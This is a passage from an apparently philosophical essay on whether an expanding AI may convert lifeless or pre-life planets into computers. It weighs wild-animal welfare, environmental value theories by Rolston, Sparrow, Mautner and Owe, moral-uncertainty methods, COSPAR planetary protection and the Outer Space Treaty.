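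Suppose a frog lays 10,000 eggs, 100 of the young become sentient, and two survive to have adult lives worth +20 each. If the other 98 have lives worth −1 each, the family's total welfare is 40 − 98 = −58. If each short life, including the early death, is worth only −0.2, the total is about +20. A biologist can count the eggs, but nobody has a reliable way to choose between −1 and −0.2.

O'Brien (2022), in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, argues that animals elsewhere would probably be no luckier than those on Earth, because the causes of suffering here are structural features of natural selection, which favours scarcity and conflict wherever it happens. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, a recent draft paper, adds that pain is a useful adaptation. Punishments seem to guide behaviour more effectively than rewards, so we should expect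 evolution to produce a lot of pain. This agrees with Shulman and Bostrom's suggestion that animals can lose more in a moment than they can gain.

The biologically minded philosophers Heather Browning and Walter Veit have defended a more positive view of wild animals' lives. The draft paper criticizes their arguments as weak, but its own case does not depend on suffering being greater overall. It argues that "more pleasure than suffering" is too low a standard for creating new beings, and too vague, since people disagree about how much pleasure could make up for, say, burning alive. This is a convincing account of how little we know, and it should also make us cautious about claiming that wild lives are bad on the whole.

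Centauri Dreams replies to the objection more instinctively, saying that life always involves suffering and yet we choose it for ourselves. This is a fair point about adult humans, but it is less persuasive for a tadpole that a beetle eats on its second day, because the animals that survive long enough to value their lives are a small and unusually lucky sample.

Another common reply is that if wild lives are so bad, we ought to exterminate the animals on Earth. The draft paper answers that someone can think it wrong to have a child and abandon it without thinking that we should kill orphans. The animals alive today mostly try to avoid death, and killing them could be wrong for that reason alone. This answer also supports the AI, because converting Planet C to prevent suffering does not kill any animals.

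In *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, the futurologist Anders Sandberg summarises a recent article that he wrote with the ethicist Asher Soryl. They contrast biocentrism, the view that life is valuable in itself, with welfarism, the view that what matters is how living beings feel. A biocentrist has a duty to seed lifeless planets if possible, while a welfarist who thinks that evolution produces more suffering than happiness should leave them lifeless. Soryl and Sandberg lean in different directions but agree that nobody should seed any planets yet. Centauri Dreams reports that they propose a moratorium, even though the expansion of the universe puts about three more galaxies out of reach each year, along with roughly a billion planets that might have supported life.

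Sivula also thinks we should hold off for now. But waiting leaves Planet A lifeless, with no animals to suffer, whereas on Planet C it lets animals evolve, and some of them will suffer. Someone who opposes seeding only because it is reckless can oppose converting Planet C for the same reason, but someone who opposes seeding because wild lives are bad has a reason to want Planet C converted.

### When preventing life is a benefit

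On the total view, foreclosure is a benefit when the lives it prevents would have been bad on balance. Suppose the 1,000 animals on Planet C would have lives worth −1 instead of +1. If the AI leaves the planet alone, the total falls from 5,000 to 4,000. Converting the planet prevents that loss, so it improves the outcome by 1,000 even if the AI's computers feel nothing. On Planet B, where such animals have a 1% chance of evolving, foreclosure is worth 10 in expectation. Better evidence that a planet will produce such animals therefore strengthens the reason to convert it.

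The animals' lives in the worked example contained 6 units of enjoyment and 5 of suffering, for a total of +1. Gottlieb says that the expected value of the future depends partly on how much weight we give to suffering compared with happiness. If a unit of suffering counts for more than 1.2 times as much as a unit of enjoyment, the total is negative and these lives are bad overall. Two people could therefore agree about every experience the animals would have and still disagree about whether the AI should prevent these lives.

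Someone who thinks that evolved lives are probably good could also favour foreclosure. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the animals' lives would be worth +1 on average and a 40% chance that they would be worth −3. The expected value is then 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 per animal. This reasoning applies only to an objector willing to rank outcomes by expected welfare, but the victimless argument has no implications for Planet B without a calculation of this kind.

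Another part of O'Brien's argument against seeding does not support conversion. He thinks that creators have duties to the sentient beings they create, and that people who send microbes to distant planets cannot fulfil those duties. An AI that leaves Planet C alone has not created the animals there, so it has no such duties to them. Someone who accepts only this part of O'Brien's argument can say that the AI should neither seed Planet A nor convert Planet C.

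If the AI's reason for converting Planet C is that wild animals suffer, it should also consider helping them. An AI that can take a planet apart might be able to cure diseases, limit the number of young that starve, or change animals to feel less pain. Sivula calls for research on whether people could seed planets in a way that keeps suffering low. The draft paper replies that nobody has shown that future humans would probably try this, let alone succeed, and it would be just as unwise to assume it of an AI. Still, if the AI could raise the animals' lives from −1 to +2, helping them would be better on the total view than converting their planet into the 100 digital minds of the worked example.

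Conversion might not prevent the suffering anyway. Tomasik (2014) warns that advanced civilisations may simulate wild animals for entertainment, for research or because they value nature, and that animals with detailed enough digital brains could suffer as real ones do. Some might only be scenery, like an insect caught in a spider's web in the corner of a virtual living room. An AI that had converted Planet C might be curious about what would have evolved there. If it ran a detailed enough simulation to find out, it could create Tavi's whole ecosystem, including all the hunger and disease, on the computers it had made from her planet, perhaps many times over.

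## Reasons to preserve lifeless worlds that do not depend on welfare

Suppose that the AI does simulate Tavi's ecosystem but leaves out the hunger and disease, so that every animal that would have lived on Planet C has a better life on the computers instead. Someone who cares only about welfare would have little reason to object. Many people would still feel that the AI had done something wrong, because it replaced a planet of seas and mountains with machinery. Several philosophers defend this feeling, though they disagree about what the loss is. Some of their views could also be reasons to preserve Planet A, to which neither version of the objection applies.

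### Planets as natural projects

The American environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston (1986), in *The Preservation of Natural Value in the Solar System*, argues that nature is creative long before there is any life. Its "projects", as he calls them, include moons, canyons and crystals as well as animals. A canyon has no interests, but it may have what Rolston calls "formed integrity", which means it stands out from its surroundings and has its own shape and history. In his view, value comes from the power to produce things, and not only from the power to experience them. Jupiter can therefore have value without supporting life or pleasing anybody. Converting a planet destroys this kind of value directly, because its mountains and the record in its rocks are lost even though its atoms survive.

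Rolston doesn't want to protect every rock. He thinks that everything nature makes has some value, but that most of it has too little to affect a decision. He proposes six rules for picking out the places that matter:

1. Respect natural places that deserve a proper name.
2. Respect exotic extremes, such as volcanoes of ice.
3. Respect places with an eventful history.
4. Respect places of active and potential creativity.
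5. Respect beautiful places.
6. Respect places that would transform how people see the world.

Rolston applies these rules fairly permissively. Engineers might simulate a nuclear meltdown on Mare Imbrium, a lava plain on the Moon, but not in the great crater Tycho. An AI that followed his rules could use most asteroids, but would need a very good reason to dismantle a whole planet.

Rolston's rule about names applies to places that strike people as deserving a name for what they are. It excludes names that mapmakers assign for convenience, such as "Planet A". This rule is awkward for an AI, because one that gives every boulder a catalogue number might never distinguish such labels from the names Rolston means.

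Rolston's rule about creativity comes closest to the objection to conversion. He says that some places in the solar system may become habitable near the end of the Sun's life, and that we should "keep open the theatre". The rule would protect both Planets B and C, but it also protects places that are merely active. Under it, Jupiter's moon Io, which erupts constantly and will almost certainly never have life, might deserve more protection than a quiet planet with a fair chance of animals. The rule therefore might not protect Tavi.

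Rolston also regards human creativity as one of nature's finest products, and thinks this entitles people to explore space and even exploit it. An AI could make the same argument for its computers. Rolston would presumably reply that we should respect what arises spontaneously. But humans arose spontaneously and then built the AI, so he would need to explain why the AI isn't also a product of nature's creativity.

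### What "intrinsic value" means on an uninhabited planet

J. Baird Callicott, in *Intrinsic Value in Nature*, says that the search for intrinsic value in nature defines environmental ethics, because without such value the subject would only be an application of ethics between humans. The term has several meanings, however. Erik Persson (2019), in *Ethics for an Uninhabited Planet*, distinguishes five. (He is not Ingmar Persson, who defended the claims of merely possible beings.)

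1. A thing has value as an end, and not only as a means to something else.
2. Its value comes from its internal properties.
3. Its value does not depend on its relations to other things.
4. It has value whether or not anyone values it.
5. It has moral standing, so that we can owe duties to it.

For a lifeless Mars, Persson thinks the important meanings are value as an end, value without a valuer, and moral standing.

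The boldest of these claims is that lifeless worlds have moral standing. Alan Marshall argued in 1993 that moral concern has spread from the men of one community to women, other peoples and animals, and should naturally extend to plants, microbes and finally rocks. Persson answers that people had a good reason for each earlier extension, and that a series of past extensions is not a reason to make another.

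Lindquist (2022), in *An Exploration of Environmental Values in Outer Space*, argues for a planet-centred ethics on different grounds. He holds that places like Mars have moral status partly because no outside purpose governs them, which could apply equally to Planets A, B and C, whatever their prospects. Persson's general objection is that we can owe duties only to something that has interests. He asks whether a piece of granite would be better off staying where it is or becoming a statue. If the granite has no point of view, nobody can answer on its behalf, and being free from outside purposes does not give it a point of view. Persson sees no reason, however, to deny moral standing to machines that have feelings. On his account, computers that an AI made from Planet A might have moral standing even though the planet itself has none.

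He also doubts that value can exist without a valuer. Even if it can, he thinks, we cannot find out which things have it, and it is unclear why it would oblige us to do anything. If putting things on top of other things (an example he borrows from Monty Python) had great objective value although nobody cared about it, it is hard to believe that we would have a duty to do it.

The remaining kind of value is the value a planet has when people value it as an end. Olympus Mons on Mars is the tallest mountain in the solar system, and people on Earth can want it to go on existing even if they will never visit or use it. Persson thinks we should take such attitudes into account, and that they explain most of what is attractive in Rolston's and Marshall's descriptions of other worlds.

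Persson also notes that people may value a planet despite its being lifeless or because it is lifeless. Rolston values planets despite their lifelessness. He admires their landscapes but regards life as a greater achievement. A geologist might value Mars because it is lifeless, since living things have altered the rocks almost everywhere on Earth. The distinction matters a great deal for Planet C, where the first cells would begin to destroy any value that depended on lifelessness. Sparing the planet from conversion would only postpone that loss, and someone determined to prevent it might even want to sterilise the planet's seas. So anyone who objects to conversion because it prevents life has to value the planet despite its being lifeless.

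### Value without anyone to whom things matter

Rolston's view still implies that a planet can be valuable even if nobody ever cares about it, and critics find this mysterious. Nothing can go well or badly for a mountain, so it is hard to say what would be bad about destroying one that no one would ever have known about. Steve Sapontzis, in *The Nature of the Value of Nature*, offers an alternative that doesn't attribute value to unfeeling things. If we respect what wild animals need and want, we will preserve much of nature for their sake. This is sensible on Earth, but a lifeless planet has no animals to preserve it for.

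The philosopher G. E. Moore argued that beauty is valuable even if nobody sees it. He imagined two worlds, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth, and thought it would be better for the beautiful one to exist, even if no one could ever see either. Many people agree, but they have to picture the two worlds to compare them, so they may only be reporting which one they would rather look at. Moore later came to think that nothing could be good in itself unless it involved consciousness.

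Rolston answers that we do not discover things in the order in which they came to exist. We first notice our own excitement at the storms on Jupiter, but the storms came long before us, and he thinks it arrogant for such recent arrivals to suppose that value arrived with them. He is obviously right that the storms are older than we are, but it does not follow that their value is equally old, just as it seems odd to say that sugar was already delicious before anything could taste it.

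A better answer is that value needs a valuer, but the valuer doesn't have to be present or benefit from what is valued. Rolston describes a view of this sort, on which tourists in Yosemite give the sequoias their value by admiring them for their age and majesty, not their usefulness as timber. People can also care about what happens to a planet after their own deaths, and even about planets that nobody has discovered. Persson suggests that if we would mind the loss of an unknown mountain grander than Olympus Mons, it is because we already value high and majestic mountains in general. This kind of value isn't mysterious, and it gives an AI some reason to leave a magnificent planet alone.

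But the reason is now only as strong as the attitudes behind it. Persson points out that other people would greatly value a living Mars, and he considers settling the disagreement either by counting the people on each side and how strongly they feel, or by looking for a compromise. Counting would favor an expanding AI, because it could turn Planet C into computers and run a trillion minds on them, creating an overwhelming majority that approved of the conversion.

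### Arrogance and insensitivity

In *The ethics of terraforming* (1999), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow starts from the character of whoever wants to remake a planet. He uses virtue ethics, which judges an act by whether a good or a bad person would do it. In his example, as described in *Reason*, a hiker in a remote place smashes some beautiful icicles. They would soon have melted, and nobody else need suffer from their loss, but the hiker has shown a blindness to beauty.

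Sparrow applies this to a lifeless Mars in Nautilus' *The Argument Against Terraforming Mars* (2017). He thinks that terraforming it would show two vices:

- **Insensitivity to beauty.** Bringing back liquid water would transform the landscape. Sparrow says that anyone who can walk through the Grand Canyon unmoved is missing something, and will also struggle with art and love, which depend on noticing beauty. He thinks that only a person with this defect could fail to see the loss of the Martian landscape as a tragedy.
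- **Hubris, or overweening pride.** Sparrow suggests that we can judge whether an ambition is excessive by asking how far we would fall if we failed. He also thinks that people should learn to look after the Earth before they try to make a home of another planet.

He does not object to exploring or even colonising other worlds, if people do so with moderation and an awareness of their own limits.

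Stoner, who reviews the arguments on both sides, also concludes that we should probably not terraform Mars. Opponents of terraforming would presumably object even more to conversion, which would destroy Olympus Mons and every other mountain that terraforming would leave standing. However, Sparrow's argument does not depend on a planet's chance of producing life, so dismantling Planet A might be worse if it has spectacular canyons and Planet C is a dull ball of cloud and mud.

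Sparrow's argument is harder to apply to an AI than to people. Sparrow thinks insensitivity is a vice because it makes a characteristically human life impossible, but an AI does not live a human life. An AI might also be perfectly sensitive. It could admire Planet A, record its whole surface in detail, and then dismantle it with real regret because a trillion happy minds needed the metal. Sparrow calls terraforming "arrogant vandalism", but that description fits less well when the AI has such a good reason.

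It is also unclear what the hiker failed to see if nothing of value was lost when the icicles broke. Sparrow writes as though the beauty is really there, which would require an account of value much like the ones Persson criticises. His approach is more convincing when the gain is trivial. An AI that levelled a mountain range to avoid a slight detour would not have harmed anybody, but people would have good reason to worry about how it might treat them.

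### Filling lifeless worlds with life

Rolston and Sparrow would preserve at least some lifeless worlds. On some other views that value things besides welfare, it would be better to bring life to those worlds.

The chemist Michael Mautner, in *Life-Centered Ethics, and the Human Future in Space*, values the pattern that all known cellular life has in common, in which genes code for proteins and proteins help to copy the genes. His biotic ethics aims to preserve this pattern, and his panbiotic ethics aims to spread it as widely as possible. If B(t) is the mass of living matter at time t, then the amount of life is

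BIOTA = ∫ B(t) dt

measured in kilogram-years. Mautner estimates that the carbon-rich asteroids could support 6 × 10^20 kilograms of living matter. Over the Sun's remaining five billion years, that comes to 3 × 10^30 kilogram-years.

Mautner would object to an AI that turned these asteroids into computers, because organisms could have used the carbon and water. He says biological life would be gone if robots replaced humans, and he wants biological brains to stay in control. In his view, the AI's digital minds would add nothing to the total amount of life, however happy they were. But he does not object to using up a lifeless world as such, since he says the greatest possible amount of life would require converting all matter into living things.

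His measure also ignores foreclosure. Suppose that Planet C could support 10^12 kilograms of microbes, and would produce its own in 300 million years. Seeding it with Earth's microbes today would add up to 3 × 10^20 kilogram-years of life over that time. Tavi would then never exist, but under his measure this would count as a loss only if it left the planet with less living matter. Mautner adds that quality of life matters and that we may wish to maximise conscious life, but his formula gives a kilogram of microbes the same weight as a kilogram of human beings.

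Mautner's main argument for valuing life in this way is also weak. He says that organisms behave as if their purpose were to survive and reproduce, that this is therefore their effective purpose, and that humans share it because they are alive. A forest fire also behaves as if its purpose were to spread. He could reply that a fire has no genes, but having genes doesn't explain why we should adopt a process's apparent purpose as our own.

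In *Greening the Universe*, Andrea Owe (2022) takes what she calls an ecocentric view, giving the highest value to the Earth's ecosphere, meaning its living things and their surroundings together, and to the continuation of its story. Individual welfare has value too, but so do species, ecosystems and natural creativity. Since Earth will eventually become uninhabitable, she thinks the story can continue only if the ecosphere spreads to terraformed planets or to habitats that people build from scratch. Habitats might be better, partly because they would disturb fewer planets. She would leave billions of other bodies as they are, and she doubts that a future with only one form of being, whether human, posthuman or AI, could be better than one with a great variety. Her objection to converting lifeless worlds into computers is therefore strongest if the computers crowd out other kinds of life.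 She allows that living things may one day merge with technology, so a few computers on barren rocks might have a place in her future.

Owe puts nature from Earth ahead of nature elsewhere when the two conflict, though she makes special allowance for extraterrestrial life. This would permit terraforming Planet C before its own life began. But she also argues that a thing's value does not depend on where or when it exists. If Earth's story matters because it is extraordinary, then Planet C's story would presumably matter too. She could reply that Earth's story has already begun, but this would favour existing life over future life, which her own principle seems to rule out.

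Applied to the three planets, the four views give roughly the following verdicts:

| View | What matters | Planet A | Planet B | Planet C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolston | Nature's creativity and its distinctive products | Spare it if it is distinctive | Spare it | Spare it |
| Sparrow | The agent's character | Spare it if it is beautiful | Same as A | Same as A |
| Mautner | The amount of organic life | Seed it or use it to feed life | Seed it | Seed it now if that means more life |
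| Owe | The continuing story of Earth's ecosphere | Leave it or bring it to life | Leave it or bring it to life | Probably leave it, but Earth's life has priority |

### "Potential future life" on Mars

In October 2020, Tavares, Buckner and colleagues put some of these questions to the scientists who were drawing up priorities for American planetary science. Their white paper, *Ethical Exploration and the Role of Planetary Protection in Disrupting Colonial Practices*, argues that space exploration will repeat the wrongs of colonialism unless people deliberately prevent it. It also says that policy must address what obligation we have towards "potential future life" on Mars, but it doesn't offer an answer. The paper raises three concerns about life that call for different arguments.

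Mars may already have undetected microbes. Tavares and colleagues believe that microbes deserve moral consideration, and they cite models in which contamination at any point on the Martian surface spreads around the whole planet. A mission that destroyed Martian microbes would destroy actual life, whether or not the microbes had welfare.

Another reason is that human visitors could disrupt "evolutionary processes already in place", even on a world with no life. Those processes would have to be chemical or geological. Unlike potential future life, they would already exist, and Rolston's view could explain why they matter. But disrupting them would not deprive any being of a future, because a sea of chemicals that might produce life is not itself a being.

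Finally, life might arise on Mars later if humans left it alone. This is the same concern as the objection to sparse-resource expansion, and the difficulties about merely possible beings all apply to it. The comparison with colonialism is least helpful here. European colonists often treated inhabited land as *terra nullius*, land belonging to nobody, and the people they dispossessed were real. On Planet C there would be nobody to dispossess. (The paper also asks about hybrid life that humans might create by going to Mars, which would exist only if they went.)

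Robert Zubrin, an aerospace engineer who has long campaigned for settling Mars, replied the next month in National Review's *Wokeists Assault Space Exploration* (2020). He called the white paper a manifesto. In the opening of his article, which PJ Media (2020) reposted, he says it "lacks technical merit" and shows how the ideologies he blames for ruining liberal-arts education could also end space exploration. Even if he is right about the paper's politics, this does not settle whether we owe anything to life that has not started yet.

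Persson discusses a more relevant doubt about whether life with moral status is likely to evolve. Brian Green finds in Kant the idea that we should leave uninhabited worlds alone for the sake of life that may evolve there, but Green thinks Mars is unlikely to produce any without help from Earth. Kant also thought that only intelligent beings have moral status, and intelligent life is even less likely. Persson would include all sentient beings, but he considers even their chances on Mars negligible. These low odds are a good reason not to worry much about future Martians, but they would not justify an AI in using Planet C, where sentient life is certain to evolve.

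### The value of an open future

Rolston's remark about keeping open the theatre suggests that a young planet's open future might be valuable in itself, apart from the lives it would contain. Suppose that a planet is exactly like Planet C, except that a nearby star will explode and sterilise it just before the first cell would have formed, so nothing will ever live there. Some people would still be sorry to see an AI dismantle it before the explosion. Since the planet has hardly any future to protect, they would be sorry to lose its present weather, volcanoes and chemistry.

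Suppose the AI spares Planet C but secretly steers its evolution, so that animals it has chosen evolve instead of those that would have evolved naturally. There are just as many animals and their lives are just as good, so total welfare is the same. Yet many people would feel that something had been lost, because an outsider had directed the planet's history. This resembles Lindquist's idea that a planet matters partly because no outside purpose governs it. This freedom from outside control seems to have value distinct from that of the lives themselves, though "independence" is a better name for it than "openness".

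Converting Planet C would also open up possible futures, so openness alone would not favour preserving it. Owe compares expanding into space to keeping a door open to many possible futures, and staying on Earth to closing it. A trillion digital minds might have more possible futures than any number of animals. An objector who prefers the futures Planet C might have if left alone has to explain why they are better. The likely answers are that they would be natural or that they would contain good lives.

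The naturalness of a planet's history probably matters little compared with welfare. If Planet C were going to produce a trillion animals in constant agony, hardly anyone would want the AI to leave it alone just to keep its history natural. But if the AI could get the same metal almost as easily from a barren asteroid, even a slight reason to let the planet develop naturally would be enough to justify using the asteroid instead.

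## Choosing what to use while the moral question is unsettled

As long as an AI can get its metal from barren asteroids, it may not have to decide whether Tavi counts morally. If it later seeks to use Planet C as well, it will have to decide, despite considerable doubt about the arguments concerning merely possible beings.

### Weighing moral views by their probability

When people are unsure about facts, they can consider how likely each possibility is and how much it matters. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, treat doubts about morality in a similar way, by maximising expected choiceworthiness. An act's choiceworthiness on a moral view is the strength of the reasons that the view gives for doing it. The agent assigns each view a probability p and each act a score s on that view, then multiplies and adds:

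expected choiceworthiness = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

The agent should then choose the act with the highest total. In the happy case, converting Planet C is worth 100 to existing beings, and leaving it alone would produce animals whose lives are worth 1,000 in total. Suppose the AI thinks there is an 80% chance that the lives it prevents count for nothing and a 20% chance that they count fully.

| View | Probability | Convert Planet C | Leave it alone |
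|---|---|---|---|
| Prevented lives count for nothing | 80% | 100 | 0 |
| Prevented lives count fully | 20% | 100 | 1,000 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 100 | 200 |

The AI should leave Planet C alone, even though it thinks Tavi probably doesn't count. It should convert the planet only if the probability that she counts is below 10%. On Planet B, where the same animals have a 1% chance of evolving, leaving the planet alone scores only 2, so the AI should convert it.

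A simpler policy is to act on whichever view seems most probable. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, object that an agent with 10% confidence in its favourite theory could choose an act that it is 90% sure is much worse than another. The policy also depends on how the agent counts theories. If the AI divides its 80% confidence that prevented lives count for nothing equally among five versions of that view, each gets 16%. The view that they count fully then becomes its favourite, although the AI is still 80% confident that they count for nothing.

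Actualism doesn't fit easily into a table like this one, because its score for leaving the planet alone depends on whether the AI does so. Greaves and Ord leave such theories out of their analysis, though they think including them wouldn't change the general result.

### Large numbers and the total view

Greaves and Ord argue that when a choice affects enough lives, this method tends to agree with the total view, even for someone who thinks the total view is probably false. The stakes grow with every additional life on the total view, but stay below some limit on most of the rival views they consider. If Planet C would produce a trillion animals at +1 each instead of a thousand, the AI should spare it unless the probability that the animals count is below one in ten billion.

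In their own example, people could settle 100,000 planets for 200,000 years each. Each planet would have a tenth of the Earth's population, with lives half as good, so it would produce as much welfare in that time as the Earth does in 100 centuries. Together, the settlements would produce ten million Earth-centuries of welfare. To launch them, the people then alive would have to accept a 10% lower quality of life for one century, losing a tenth of an Earth-century of welfare. On the total view, the gain is a hundred million times the loss, so even someone who is almost certain that only existing people count should support the settlements.

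This result does not necessarily protect Planet C. The total view also counts the digital minds that an AI could run on computers made from the planet's metal, and these minds would greatly outnumber the animals if Bostrom's figures are right. The method could then favour conversion just as strongly.

Other views can also have stakes that grow without limit. Suppose the AI gives 40% of its confidence to the total view and 10% to a critical-level view with a level of 10. Greaves and Ord note that the two together act like a single critical-level view with 50% of the AI's confidence and a level of 2. Each animal at +1 then makes the outcome slightly worse, and a trillion of them make it much worse. Greaves and Ord think it reasonable to suppose that the extra people in their examples would have welfare above the weighted average of plausible critical levels, but they acknowledge that mediocre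 lives could reverse the conclusion. Wild animals may well have such lives.

The average view can cause the same problem. According to *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, if a choice leaves enough beings unaffected, the average view ranks the options as a critical-level view would, with the critical level set at those beings' average welfare. If they are better off on average than Planet C's animals would be, each additional animal counts as a loss.

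Greaves and Ord's list leaves out suffering-focused views. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, observes that asymmetric views, which give more weight to suffering than to happiness, have no limit either, just like the total view. The animals in the worked example had 6 units of enjoyment and 5 of suffering each, so leaving them to evolve scores +1 per animal on the total view and −5 on the simplest suffering-focused view. If the AI were divided between these two views, it should spare the planet only if it thought the total view more than five times as likely as the other. A larger number of animals would make the choice more important but wouldn't change that threshold.

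### Whether the scores can be compared

The method requires the scores from different theories to be on the same scale. Greaves and Ord illustrate the difficulty by comparing four people whose lives are worth 50 with sixteen whose lives are worth 25. The larger population is better by 200 on the total view and worse by 25 on the average view. Someone who gives the two views equal probability might conclude that the larger population is better. But multiplying all the average view's scores by a million, which doesn't change its rankings, would make the smaller population score far higher overall. Neither theory contains a rule for choosing between the two scales.

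Greaves and Ord discuss three responses. The first is to find something on which the theories agree. The table for Planet C does this by assuming that a unit of welfare for an existing being is worth the same on both views, so they disagree only about whose welfare counts. The second is to give each theory an equal say, for instance by scoring its best option 1 and its worst option 0. On this scale, converting Planet C scores 0.8 and leaving it alone scores 0.2, which reverses the verdict. The third is to hold that all moral theories already share a common scale, but the AI would still have to work out where each theory belongs on it.

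The first response seems best for views that differ only about whose welfare counts. If each theory has equal influence on the decision, a trillion animals would matter no more than one. But even the first response doesn't let us compare Tavi's welfare with the "formed integrity" that Rolston sees in a canyon, because the two theories measure different kinds of things.

### When tiny probabilities take over

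A related objection is that the method lets very improbable views determine the choice. In an example that Greaves and Ord adapt from Bostrom, an unarmed mugger promises to use secret powers to give you any benefit you name if you hand over your wallet. However little you trust him, you can name a benefit so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value, yet nearly everyone would keep it.

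Greaves and Ord reply that rejecting expected value altogether would be an overreaction, since it also explains why it makes sense to insure a home against an unlikely fire. They think choices about extinction and space settlement are more like buying insurance. They suggest that nobody who knows the state of the debate should give the total view less than about a 1% chance of being true. But they accept that some readers will reasonably see their results as a reason to abandon expected value.

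Sparing Planet C is also more like insurance, because its animals are certain to evolve and a fair number of philosophers think such lives would count. Planet B could be more like the mugging. If it had a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing animals, an AI that gave up a large, certain benefit to protect it would be relying on an enormous number of beings to make up for the tiny probability. This would be a problem even for an AI with no moral doubts.

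### Waiting before converting

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open in case one learns something that would change it. Once an AI has converted Planet C, it can't restore the planet if it becomes convinced that the prevented lives counted. An AI that waits can still convert the planet later.

Suppose the AI thinks there is only a 5% chance that the prevented lives count. Converting the planet is worth 100, while leaving it alone is worth 1,000 if those lives count and nothing if they don't, so leaving it alone permanently has an expected value of 50. If the AI could learn the answer by waiting, it could spare the planet if the lives count and convert it if they don't, which has an expected value of 145. Even an AI that expects to convert the planet should therefore wait if the delay would reduce the expected value by less than 45.

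The figure of 45 holds only if the AI is certain to learn the answer. Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, point out that philosophers have studied ethics for millennia without reaching a consensus. They mention proposals to postpone large decisions about the cosmos while people think them over, perhaps under the guidance of an AI, but don't try to settle whether this would be wise. If the AI had a one-in-ten chance of learning the answer, waiting would be worth 4.5.

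Delay also has a downside, which Bostrom measured in lives that never happen because nobody is using the stars. This loss comes mainly from starlight, since uncollected light is gone, while a planet's metal will still be there in a million years. An AI that didn't want to wait could therefore start collecting light at once, provided that it didn't shade the planet, and decide about the metal later.

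The AI also has limited time to decide, because its rule forbids converting the planet once it has living cells. But if life takes hundreds of millions of years to start, the AI can spend thousands of years thinking with little risk of missing its chance. Even someone who expects wild animals to have terrible lives can accept this delay, since nothing on the planet will suffer until animals evolve. The greater danger may be that a less patient rival takes the planet first.

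### Using barren rocks first

An AI can postpone the disagreement about prevented lives by using barren rocks first. Existing beings get the same metal as they would from Planet C, and the AI can use it to run the same digital minds, which matter on the total view. Using the rocks doesn't prevent Tavi from existing. Most people who value landscapes can accept this order if the AI avoids unusually beautiful or distinctive places. Mautner would rather keep carbon-rich asteroids for living things, and on Knutsson's view there is no reason to create the digital minds. But neither Mautner nor Knutsson would prefer that the AI start with Planet C just for its metal.

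The advice doesn't help for long if the AI keeps growing. The whole asteroid belt has only about 1/2,500 of the Earth's mass, so an AI that wanted a great deal of rock would soon turn to planets. In a system like ours, the three other rocky planets together have roughly the mass of the Earth. Suppose all three were barren and the total rock the AI had used doubled every 20 years. Once it had used them up, the wet planet would sustain its growth for only another 20 years. After that, it would need to use giant planets or the star, go elsewhere, or stop growing.

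So if the AI's goal is growth, it loses little by sparing the wet planet. On the total view, however, the planet's metal could support extra minds for billions of years, so giving it up permanently could be a large loss. The AI would then still have to weigh the animals against those minds.

Water may also be a problem. Dry asteroids can supply iron in place of a planet, but they can't supply water, and much of the ice in our solar system is on moons that may have oceans beneath the surface. An AI that needed ice would have to find out which of these moons were barren.

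### Looking for life before using a world

The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, publishes a policy on protecting other worlds from contamination. In the latest version, COSPAR (2026) assumes that organisms from Earth can reproduce only above −28°C and where water activity, a measure of how available water is to living things, is at least 0.5 (pure water has a value of 1). An AI could use limits like these to do a first sort of worlds. A small rock that has always been dry and frozen would need little further attention, while a world with warm water inside would need a lot.

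The AI could then study the second group from a distance, looking for gases that would soon disappear from the atmosphere unless something kept producing them. If it found none, it could land sterilised probes at varied sites, test for complex organic molecules and cells, and drill into any water below the surface. Sterilising the probes would matter because a microbe from Earth could be mistaken for a native one, or kill the native ones before anybody found them.

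A negative result would make hidden life less likely without ruling it out. Suppose a planet has a 1% chance of hidden life, and a survey would find that life nine times in ten if it were there. After the survey finds nothing, the chance is about 0.1%. A second survey would lower it further if the first could have missed life by chance. Repeating the survey won't help if the life it misses is too deep for the drills or too strange for the instruments to detect. COSPAR's limits are based on organisms from Earth, and COSPAR warns in its policy that native life could exist in environments that seem hostile to all known biology.

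Even a perfect survey would not protect Planet C, because its seas are lifeless today. It also could not show how likely a planet like B was to produce life, how well any animals would live, or whether the AI owes anything to beings it prevents from existing.

### The rules that exist now

Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to explore the Moon and other celestial bodies "so as to avoid their harmful contamination" and to prevent material they bring back from harming the Earth's environment. These duties do not mention life on other worlds, present or future, and they were not written for an AI that dismantles planets. Under Article VI, states are responsible for what private organisations do in space and must supervise them, so a company could not escape the treaty by leaving everything to AI. But *How to Make the Future Better*, a 2025 essay from the research organisation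 Forethought, points out that it is unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the treaty.

COSPAR's policy gives more detailed guidance on avoiding contamination, but it is voluntary. It sorts missions into five categories, the last two of which COSPAR's panel summarised in slides for the National Academies in December 2025:

- **Category I** covers missions to bodies of no direct interest for understanding chemical evolution or the origin of life.
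- **Category II** covers missions to bodies that are of interest, but where there is only a remote chance that contamination would spoil later research. Most missions to small bodies belong in one of these first two categories.
- **Category III** covers flybys and orbiters at places where that chance is significant.
- **Category IV** covers mainly landers at such places, including Mars and icy worlds such as Europa.
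- **Category V** covers missions that return to Earth, with tighter restrictions unless scientists think that the body they visited has no native life.

The 2026 version puts missions to icy worlds in Category III unless the mission team can justify Category II, because several moons besides Europa and Enceladus may have hidden oceans.

The policy comes fairly close to protecting Planet C, because it says that missions should not compromise the study of chemistry that comes before life. An AI that boiled away the planet's seas would certainly do that. But the policy's purpose is to protect research, so an AI that had finished studying the planet might argue that the policy no longer gave it any reason not to use it. COSPAR also limits the protection to 50 years from launch for a mission to Mars, and to 1,000 years from the start of this century for icy worlds. If life on Planet C took 200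 million years to begin, as it may have done on Earth, the longer period would cover one 200,000th of that time.

### Proposals for limiting expansion

Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, propose that people develop no more than one-eighth of the solar system. They say this would still allow a great deal of use, because an eighth of the asteroid belt's iron is more than a million times the Earth's known reserves of iron ore. The limit is meant to warn later generations while they still have time to adapt. If use doubles every 20 years, it would grow from an eighth of the solar system to all of it in 60 years.

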